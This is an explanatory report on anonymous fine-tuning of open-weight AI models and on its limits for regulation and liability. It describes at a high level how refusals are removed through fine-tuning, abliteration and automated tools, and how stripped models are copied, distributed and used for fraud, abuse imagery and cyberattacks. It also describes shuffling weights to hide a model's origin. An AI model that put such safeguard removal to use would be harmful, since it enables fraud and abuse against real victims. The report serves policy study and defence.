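# Anonymous fine-tuning of open-source AI models and the limits it places on safety regulation and liability

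## What does it mean to run or modify an AI model anonymously?

Anonymous fine-tuning is the further training of a publicly downloadable AI model by someone whose legal identity the authorities, or a person the model harms, cannot establish with reasonable effort. The person may want to improve the model's Basque or to stop it from refusing to help with fraud. Either way, they can do the work on a private computer and release the result under an invented name. Safety rules and liability law both act on people, since regulators impose duties on them and victims sue them. How much of either still works when the person can't be identified depends first on what a model is and what someone can do with a copy of it.

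### Weights, and what "open" means

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training, which sets the weights, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks. Running a trained model costs far less. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further help from the developer.

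An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies and newspapers often call such models "open-source", usually wrongly. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compared Meta's Llama 3.2 with the software industry's definition of open source and found that it failed on several counts. Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed forbidden purposes, and Meta did not release the training data. Without the data, an outsider can modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Being unable to rebuild the model matters a good deal for competition but very little for anonymity, because people can modify it without the training data.

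Licences give developers only modest control. Permissive licences grant broad rights to use, change and share the model, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they leave little legal room to restrict later use. A stricter licence is still a promise by the person who accepts it, and the developer has to find that person to enforce it.

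### Safeguards and the ways of changing a model

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and use separate filters to check requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run the model themselves can trivially switch such filters off. The trained-in safeguards are part of the model's weights, so users get them when they download the model, but they can also change those weights.

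The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Nobel and colleagues imagine engineers retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. The same technique adapts models to legal drafting or to minority languages, and it can also stop a model from refusing requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, reports that harmless and widely used training sets can weaken a model's safeguards. A modifier may therefore weaken them without meaning to or noticing.

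Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because the modifier leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Weights sit in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA expresses the change to that table as the product of two smaller tables, for instance one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. The result, called an adapter, is a small file that its maker can share separately from the model.

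Direct editing changes selected weights by calculation, without further training. "Abliteration" is the use of direct editing to remove a model's ability to refuse requests. Hadley (2026), writing as director of Tech Against Terrorism, notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that abliteration can also make the model perform measurably worse.

Compression lets people run larger models at home. Quantization does this by storing each weight less precisely, which lowers quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Distillation, another method, trains a smaller model to reproduce much of a larger one's performance. The largest models are still too big even when compressed. One with 2.8 trillion weights would take up roughly 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, and Hadley considers a model of that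 size beyond an individual's home hardware. Running it requires owning or renting a small data centre, and renting usually means becoming a provider's customer, so for now full anonymity is easier with small and medium-sized models than with the most capable ones.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider therefore has user accounts, can keep logs, and can turn the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company withdrew both models from all customers that day. It had been keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate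 attempts to get round the safeguards. Access was back by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A provider may not know who holds an account, however. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it could not check nationality in real time. Providers have begun to verify identity for some uses. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic will disclose verification data where valid legal process requires it. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks on people and businesses for certain products and models.

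Hadley notes that running a downloaded model involves no account, no log, no terms of service and no provider who could withdraw access. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies already stored elsewhere keep working.

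Anonymity depends more on who operates the computer than on who made the model. Many firms host open-weight models for customers, who then have accounts with those firms. OpenAI sells fine-tuning of closed models, but customers must store their training data on its servers, and the data must comply with its rules. Avoiding a provider's oversight can be legitimate, since many people run models locally to keep sensitive data from third parties.

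### One model, six steps

Suppose an invented company, Norvale, trains a model called Heron, with 8 billion weights, and releases it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is the main hosting site for open models and, by its own count, holds over 2 million of them. At release, the developer's identity is fully public. Norvale's name is on the model's page, and the company has an office and a bank account.

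A programmer then downloads Heron without logging in. Norvale could learn something about the download from a log that publishers on Hugging Face's top business plan can buy, according to the site's *Publisher Analytics*. Each line gives the time, the country, the region or city, and a scrambled code that stands for the user's account, or for the internet address if the visitor has not logged in. Norvale cannot turn the code back into the original. Hugging Face itself holds more, since it records internet addresses, session locations and device details, according to ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*, a summary of the site's privacy policy. Norvale could instead have "gated" the model, which would require users to log in and request access, as the Dell Enterprise Hub explains. Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* form requires a legal name, a date of birth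 and an organisation. Such a form gives the developer a name, but the applicant could have typed a false one.

The modification leaves the least evidence. The programmer fine-tunes Heron on a home computer until it stops refusing harmful requests, which makes it a stripped model. The only evidence is on the programmer's own disk. If the programmer had rented a machine instead, the computing provider would have an account and probably a payment record, but it would not necessarily know what the customer had trained.

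The programmer then uploads the model under the name "greywren". Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require anyone opening an account to give an email address, a username and an accurate full name, but do not list an identity document. The same terms make greywren solely responsible for what greywren posts. The public sees the pseudonym, and Hugging Face holds the email address, the typed name and the connection data. If the programmer typed a false name, used a throwaway address and masked the connection, these records do not identify them.

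A stranger with the username "modelbarn" now compresses greywren's version for laptops and republishes it. Hugging Face allows this because anyone who makes a repository public grants all other users a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, alter and distribute its contents through the site. The site now holds a second set of account details, for a person who has never spoken to greywren and doesn't know the programmer's name. If greywren then closes the account, Hugging Face undertakes to try to delete the user's information and repositories within 90 days, though it may keep information for legal reasons. It does not delete copies that other users have made, so the modified model can stay online after the site has deleted its record of greywren.

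Finally, someone gets modelbarn's file from a friend on a memory stick, disconnects from the internet, and has the model write messages in which a grandson in trouble begs for money. A pensioner sends her savings. No provider logged the requests, and nobody recorded the handover of the file. Tse and colleagues write that once a model's weights are out, its developer can neither observe how people use them nor attribute a given misuse to a source. The only remaining evidence would be the phone number and the bank transfer, which investigators may or may not be able to trace.

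Any record kept along this chain covers only one account or one download, and no one is required to link these records. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

### Three kinds of anonymity, three kinds of actor

People use "anonymous" for situations that call for different remedies. In the simplest one, no identifying record exists. No record links the fraudster with the memory stick to the model, for example, so a court order would be useless. Only a rule that created a record earlier, such as at download, could have changed that, and only for people who got their copy through official channels.

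A pseudonym is different because it can sometimes be traced. If greywren signed up with an everyday email address from a home connection, court orders to Hugging Face and the internet provider might well reveal a name. But greywren is still anonymous to the pensioner, who has neither the money nor the legal standing of a prosecutor. Cost and time are the obstacles in this case, and rules on how long companies keep records matter.

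Someone can be publicly identified and still be beyond the reach of the courts. If greywren had posted under a real name and photograph from a country that neither extradites its citizens nor enforces foreign judgments, more record-keeping would not have helped. The victim would still have no remedy, even though greywren would not be anonymous in the ordinary sense. Debates about open models often confuse being out of legal reach with being anonymous.

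It also matters whose identity is missing. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They stress that one tier can supply another, since a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for people who couldn't have done so themselves. Finding a user therefore stops one fraud, while finding the modifier may prevent the next altered model but leaves copies of the last one in circulation. The redistributor, modelbarn, may have done no more than shrink a popular file and may not know what greywren changed. Identifying any one of them does not identify the others. Police who seize the fraudster's laptop may find the name "modelbarn" on the file and still not know who greywren is.

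### Why the law needs a person

Regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as testing a model, registering it or keeping its safeguards in place. To enforce those duties, an authority must know whom to notify, whose premises to inspect and whom to fine. Liability applies after harm has occurred. To get compensation, the victim has to name a defendant, show that this person's conduct caused the loss, and then collect the money. Liability is also supposed to make people careful in advance, but it gives those who expect never to be found little reason to be careful.

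The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. In the invented case, a practical problem arises before that question of principle. The June 2026 order took effect within hours because the government could send a letter to a company that controlled the machines. With greywren's version of Heron, a regulator does not know where to send a letter, and the pensioner does not know whom to name in her claim.

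## How easily are safeguards removed, and how far do stripped models spread?

In the hypothetical case, one programmer with a home computer stopped Heron from refusing harmful requests. Researchers and journalists have done the same to real models since 2023, and the costs they have published have been low from the start. The work used to take some technical knowledge but now takes very little.

### Cost, time and skill

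Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early tests of how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 (the 7-billion-weight version) and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of examples. They then had GPT-4 score the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction, even though developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train the safeguards in.

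OpenAI knew which account had ordered the fine-tuning and could have inspected the examples, whereas nobody could have inspected those used on Llama 2. Inspection would not have been enough, because a second set of ten examples also broke the safeguards without containing anything openly harmful. Qi and colleagues also found that harmless training sets can accidentally weaken the safeguards in both models, though to a lesser degree. If a fine-tuned model answers some dangerous requests, that is therefore only weak evidence that the person who modified it intended it to.

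Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, compared the cost of stripping a model with the cost of training it. Meta had reported using about 1.7 million hours of processor time to train the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights. At rental prices, that comes to between $3 million and $6 million. Other developers made a stripped version for about $200, at most one fifteen-thousandth of the training cost. Stripped versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 appeared online within two days of its release.

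In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety group Alice, used free software from a public code site to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. According to the report, which The Irish Times published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 also wrote code for stealing card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. The software's developer said he had stripped Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment. The demonstration used only a few questions and did not measure how often the models complied or how good their answers were, but it showed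 how little skill removing safeguards now takes.

Newer models may be better at resisting the removal of their safeguards. The developer of one removal method has said that the established approach increasingly fails on them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Two pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young applied the same direct-editing methods to both models in each pair, with the same search budget, and then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. Another model judged the answers.

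Safeguards had not become uniformly harder to remove from newer models. After the established methods were applied, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than its predecessor. After a more recent method, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. The newer OLMo model showed the clearest resistance. It still refused 42 to 68 per cent of the requests after the established methods, far more than its predecessor, but that resistance gave it little protection against the more recent method, which reduced its refusals to 11 per cent.

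The individual figures are uncertain. When Young repeated the procedure on the two smallest models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 percentage points, and Young ran each method only once on the larger models. The figures also understate what other modifiers can achieve. For two of the newer models, other people had already published stripped versions that refused 1.4 and 0.7 per cent of the requests, compared with 14.0 and 10.8 per cent for Young's best versions. Developers can train a model to withstand particular edits, but a modifier who fails with one method can try another without any provider tracking the attempts.

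### Refusal and capability

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it could already do, but does not make it more capable. A model gets most of its knowledge and skill from the long first stage of training, on enormous quantities of text. Later safety training teaches it to decline certain requests and leaves that knowledge largely intact. Stripping a model that contains little information about viruses does not add any.

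Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 17 participants had one to three hours to play a terrorist trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because people today have considerable immunity to it, which makes a new pandemic unlikely. Participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none specialised in virology. They put openly malicious requests to the original Llama 2 and the stripped version side by side. The original almost always refused, while the stripped version nearly always tried to help.

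No participant came away with a complete plan, although one came very close. The stripped model invented references and got facts wrong, and participants lost a lot of time to its mistakes. The researchers found that the original model had the same capabilities, which users could access if they worked hard enough to get around its refusals. They also spent about $20 on further training the stripped model on virology papers, but saw no appreciable gain in accuracy.

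The experiment cannot show how much the stripped model added to what a search engine would have supplied, because everyone could search the web and no group worked with the web alone. Gopal and colleagues note that the scientific literature holds enough information for a skilled person to map out several routes. They worried more about future models, which is why they proposed making developers liable for very large harms. The results do show that the refusals limited what people could get from the original model and that $200 was enough to remove them.

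Young measured capability directly and found that, across 42 edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between -4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Most edits therefore reduced capability only slightly, and none improved it much. Young also cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 per cent, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

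The harm from removing a model's safeguards depends on the task. A small model can already write a convincing begging message or an abusive sexual story, so refusal was the main barrier to these uses, and removing it is enough. Building a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network requires knowledge that a small model lacks. A stripped version will answer such requests, but often with errors that a novice cannot detect. Experts can detect these errors, but they also have less need for the model.

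Stripped models become more capable as the underlying models improve. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The Financial Times put the historical lag between the best closed models and their open rivals at six to twelve months. Someone who spends ten minutes modifying a current model gets a much more capable one than someone who spent $200 modifying Llama 2, almost entirely because of the original developer's work.

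### Modifiers and redistributors

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) is the most detailed survey of who makes and distributes stripped models. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched the site with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page holding the files of one model or dataset, so several may hold versions of the same model.

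GPT-5, a language model, then sorted the candidates, rejecting 30 per cent as false hits and keeping 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models, whose uploaders had deliberately removed the safeguards. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which repackage an existing stripped model for ordinary computers without changing its behaviour. The rest were 547 blends of stripped models with others and 178 datasets that the survey classed as malicious. GPT-5 went through the material once, and no person checked its decisions against a hand-labelled sample. The totals are estimates, because 10a Labs did not measure how often the sorting was wrong or how many stripped models the search had missed.

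At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original stripped model. Of these, 61 per cent published only one, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the total. Output averaged about 89 originals a month for the first 22 months, then about 338 a month in the four and a half months from November 2025. A free program that automates the work came out at the start of that second period and accounted for more than half of all new originals in its first month. The number of accounts grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 by the period's end.

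Automation explains only part of the increase. If the program's share stayed near 54 per cent, as it did in early 2026, people using other methods were still producing some 155 originals a month, well above the earlier rate. But the program allowed people to take part without a working knowledge of how a model operates internally, which modifiers had needed before. Its users were also more likely to publish again. About half published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who relied on fine-tuning.

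Copying stripped models is largely separate from making them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the modifiers also redistributed. Three accounts had published 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, is run by a self-described team that takes requests from the public and has some 3,000 discussions on its request page. The second had published 936, selected from models advertised as uncensored in their names or descriptions. The third belongs to a student developer in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, about 6 per cent of them stripped. This developer's position resembles modelbarn's in the invented case.

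Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the number varied widely. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 originals. Once such copies exist, deleting the modifier's own page does little to make the model unavailable. The second-largest redistributor's account has disappeared from Hugging Face since the survey, and 10a Labs says that the account's models survive in copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

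Modifiers worked mostly with well-known models of modest size. Western developers made the underlying model in 57 per cent of cases and Chinese developers in 38 per cent. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent at the start of 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed a little under half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than a preference for Chinese ones. About 41 per cent of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the sizes best suited to private use at home.

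10a Labs did not try to identify the account holders in its survey. The 1,055 accounts could represent fewer people, if some run several, or more, if teams share accounts. Not all of them hide their involvement. One commercial AI company openly commissioned a stripped model from an established modifier and sells access to it, and other users have published 73 repackaged versions. Some modifiers strip models as ordinary business and others as a hobby, and an invented username alone does not show which.

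### Why the counts differ

A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, more than three times the 3,471 originals in the later survey. The two teams counted different things, so the lower figure does not show that the number of uncensored models fell.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models by searching for telltale words and for the names of popular models. Many descriptions on Hugging Face are incomplete, so the researchers mapped relations between the models, such as which model another was built from and what data it was trained on. They then trained a classifier to infer from these relations whether a model lacked safeguards. As a check, they put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models it had flagged. Those models complied 69 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for a comparison group of 22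 models with safeguards. The labels are rough, since many "uncensored" models still refuse some requests and ordinary ones comply with some.

Three quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies, which the later survey counts separately. Lin's team also included models that had never had safeguards. Their most popular example, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model that the French company Mistral itself released without built-in moderation. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if someone had deliberately altered its safety behaviour.

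| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the models appeared | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Models that someone trained, fine-tuned or edited | 1,620 by training or fine-tuning, 548 by direct editing | 3,471 |
| Blends of several models | 744 | 547 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Models that never had safeguards | Included | Excluded |
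| Headline figure | 11,598 | 3,471 originals (12,360 repositories in all) |

On the closest comparison the table allows, the figure rises from about 2,170 to 3,471, although the later survey leaves out everything before 2024. The comparison is still loose because the two teams used different search terms and classifiers. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found 8,608 uncensored models, and Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. Tag counts can miss models because uploaders choose the tags and can leave them off to avoid attention.

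All these surveys cover mainly Hugging Face. When Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms, they found 3,826 of their models there as well, a third of the total. The surveys all find thousands of distinct stripped models and an even larger number of copies, but they miss any models that people never publish.

### What people build with them

Most people use models through other programs, and projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, give some idea of how programmers intend to use stripped models. 10a Labs searched the site for references to stripped models, found 44,705 candidate projects and narrowed them to 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to one. Of these applications, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were security tools and 16 per cent were programs for processing documents. Sexual role-play or stories were offered by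 92 projects.

The survey classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that safeguards would block. It classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. A security tool's code can look the same whether a company uses it to test its own network or an attacker uses it to break into someone else's.

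New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the automated removal program existed. 10a Labs links the rise to a service that lets programmers install a ready-compressed model with a single command, which 43 per cent of the applications mention. One family of stripped models, available through that service by default, powers 30 per cent of the applications. Programmers seem to have cared more about convenience than about the number of stripped models on offer.

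The 25 per cent figure depends heavily on definitions. Lin and colleagues had two human reviewers examine a smaller set of 229 such applications. They judged 14 of them malicious, about 6 per cent, and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. They applied the label to only a few kinds of service and used earlier data, so the two shares don't directly conflict. The applications' low popularity is another reason for caution. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") between them, an average of seven each, so many are probably small personal projects that few people ever ran.

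### Documented harm

Sexual material offers some of the plainest evidence because a fake nude picture injures the person in it as soon as it circulates, without the user having to acquire a laboratory or break into a network. In June 2026 Transformer, the publication for which Stokel-Walker writes, reported that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. Such tools turn ordinary pictures of real people into sexual ones. Unlike most victims, these politicians were well known and had access to lawyers.

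The evidence about children in these studies concerns text. Lin and colleagues describe a commercial role-play service with subscribers, a payment system and more than 14,000 active users. It ran on two openly available stripped models, which it had renamed so that customers would not recognise them. According to press reports based on hacked data, the service held prompts describing child sexual abuse. Its operators had rules against such prompts and began removing them, but some users then disguised the children in their scenarios as adults playing a part. When someone runs the same model at home, no operator can remove such prompts, and the abuse may never come to light.

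For cyberattacks, the most direct official evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which advises organisations on defending against software that carries out attacks with AI agents, reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. Attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with either cheap, capable open models or access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

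The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. Experiments on stripped models have likewise found that removing safeguards makes existing abilities easier to use. In its wider assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their goals.

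The NCSC's statement is limited evidence about stripped models. It groups open models with resold access without indicating how many attacks involved each, and it does not say whether the open models had lost their safeguards. An attacker may get what they need from an unmodified model by describing the work as a security test. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier that month officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. The two statements are compatible, since the autumn attacks targeted old weaknesses. Together they suggest that AI-assisted crime is growing and that nobody has yet worked out what share of it depends on modified open models.

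### What downloads and repositories cannot show

The developer of the automated removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 stripped models and had downloaded them 13 million times. The 10a Labs survey's figures imply far fewer models, only around 800 originals from that program by early March 2026. Two more months of production would account for part of the gap, and the developer may have been counting copies as well. In Lin and colleagues' data, the average uncensored model had 15,461 downloads, but only 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a few very popular models pull the average up. Several of those are base models that never had safeguards to remove.

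Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A server that fetches the same file every time it restarts can add hundreds to the total, and a curious person may try a model for an evening and then delete it. Some downloads come from researchers testing stripped models, as Lin's team did with 84 of them, and others come from novelists, security testers and people tired of needless refusals. The counts don't distinguish any of these people from fraudsters.

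The same figures leave out some of the people who matter most, including the man in the invented case who got his copy on a memory stick and any criminal group that strips a model for its own use and never uploads it. Because stripping a model now takes ten minutes, such a group has little reason to download a stranger's version from a public page. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings. In some of them, experienced users explained to others how to set up their own systems. A fall in the number of public repositories could therefore mean that fewer people were using stripped models, or only that fewer were publishing them.

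Even a confirmed crime is hard to connect with a model. To conclude that a stripped model caused a harm, an investigator would have to know that the offender used one, and that without it the offender would have failed, given up or done less damage. In the pensioner's case the second point matters as much as the first, because fraudsters were impersonating grandsons long before they had language models to write for them. Investigators usually can't tell from a message or a piece of malicious code which model produced it, and they tend to find out only when they get hold of the computer that ran the model, or the records of a company that ran it.

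## Can an anonymous modifier or user be identified afterwards?

A seized computer or a company's records can also show who was using a model, and police have used such evidence to catch people who thought they were anonymous. Most of the useful records come from services such as hosting sites, internet providers, banks and messaging apps. Investigators can often work out from the model file which earlier models it was built from, but this doesn't identify the person who modified it.

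### Accounts, addresses and court orders

Suppose the pensioner's lawyer wants to know who greywren is. The lawyer would usually need two court orders. The first makes the hosting site disclose the account's details and the internet addresses it connected from, with times. The second makes the internet provider disclose which subscriber had that address at that time. Either company may have already deleted its records. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, and a service that masks connections may keep no logs at all. A successful trace identifies whoever pays for the connection, who may share it with family or café customers.

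In the United States, a claimant can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for these orders while the case is under way. Courts do not grant them automatically, because American law protects anonymous speech. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous person, to specify the offending statements and to produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs that evidence against the right to speak anonymously. Delaware's Supreme Court set a similar test in Doe v. Cahill (2005). In England, the 1973 Norwich Pharmacal decision allows courts to order a third party involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, to name the wrongdoer.

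These rules suit a claim against the author of a libel better than one against greywren. The pensioner would need evidence that greywren had wronged her, but greywren only uploaded a model that two strangers later passed on. It is harder to persuade a court to order disclosure of a modifier's name when the modifier's link to the harm is weaker. Her claim against the fraudster is much stronger, but he has no hosting account to ask about, so she would have to start from his phone number and the bank transfer.

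Payments can help identify a modifier who sells stripped models or takes paid commissions, because banks and card companies generally know who their customers are. Cryptocurrency makes tracing harder, though many currencies record every transfer publicly, and an exchange that converts the coins to ordinary money may hold the owner's identity documents. Greywren gave the model away and used a home computer, so there are no payments to trace.

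### How investigators found four people and groups

In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children. They allege that he made thousands of them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram reported his account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which alerted the police, and investigators then found further evidence on his devices. The police traced him through his Instagram account rather than the image generator, and Instagram would have had nothing to report if he had kept the images to himself.

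In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for making and selling child abuse images, and for related offences. He had used Daz 3D, a graphics program with an AI function, to make the images from ordinary photographs of real children. Police found him because he offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom.

Microsoft's suit against ten unnamed people, filed in Virginia in December 2024, shows that a civil claim can start before the defendants are identified. According to the company, the defendants had used stolen customer credentials to access its hosted image generator and bypass the safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members then began blaming one another, some of them in messages to Microsoft's lawyers, and in February 2025 the company named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.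 Microsoft had its own server records, a website to seize and plenty of money for lawyers, none of which the pensioner has.

People also reveal their identities by mistake. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market built on anonymity software, stayed hidden for more than two years. A tax investigator then found an early forum post promoting the site, and another post under the same username with an email address containing the founder's full name. Modifiers who publish for years under one pseudonym and answer users' questions have many more chances to make such a mistake than someone who uploads one file from a throwaway account.

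### Tracing a model's ancestry

Research on model provenance tries to establish which model descends from which. Exact copies are easy to recognise by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so police with the fraudster's laptop could match his file to modelbarn's. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so investigators have to compare modified models in other ways.

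*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the weights of two models to check whether they were trained independently. Each layer of a model contains many units whose order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so the fifth unit of one model has no relation to the fifth unit of a separately trained model. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both. With only ten units, a perfect match would occur by chance once in about 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

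The researchers applied several such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that training, so greywren's version of Heron would be easy to recognise.

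A modifier who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats these tests without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built another test that realigns the units first. It recognised all the related pairs they tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact probability of error. It also cannot trace a distilled model to its source, because a model trained from scratch on another's answers has its own weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two other weight comparisons gave clearly lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned models, while its own method's scores stayed close to the maximum of 1.

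Sometimes an investigator can only query a model, for instance when a website runs it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another in such cases. The researchers send both models the same random prompts and count how often they agree on the next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers use control models to measure how much agreement is normal. They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the parent models the test named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true ones. When the researchers already suspected a particular parent, almost every match was correct.

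Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. When only four were used, picked at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported links were correct. Independently made models can also resemble each other because their developers used similar data. Nikolić and colleagues did not test modifiers who tried to disguise a model's origin, as a careful offender would.

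Even a perfect match would only connect files. In the invented case, it would link the fraudster's copy to modelbarn's, modelbarn's to greywren's, and greywren's to Heron. That could tell the police which accounts to ask about, which might help if one of the uploaders had given a real name. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2, but the weights could not show who had leaked it. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access was responsible. A company that has given a file to a few customers has a short list of suspects. Norvale has no such list because it gave Heron to everyone.

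Tracing is also difficult on a large scale. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and they say that tracing models blended from several parents remains a largely unsolved problem. They also found that none of the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded model families of 2025 mentioned provenance methods, although developers may use them without reporting it.

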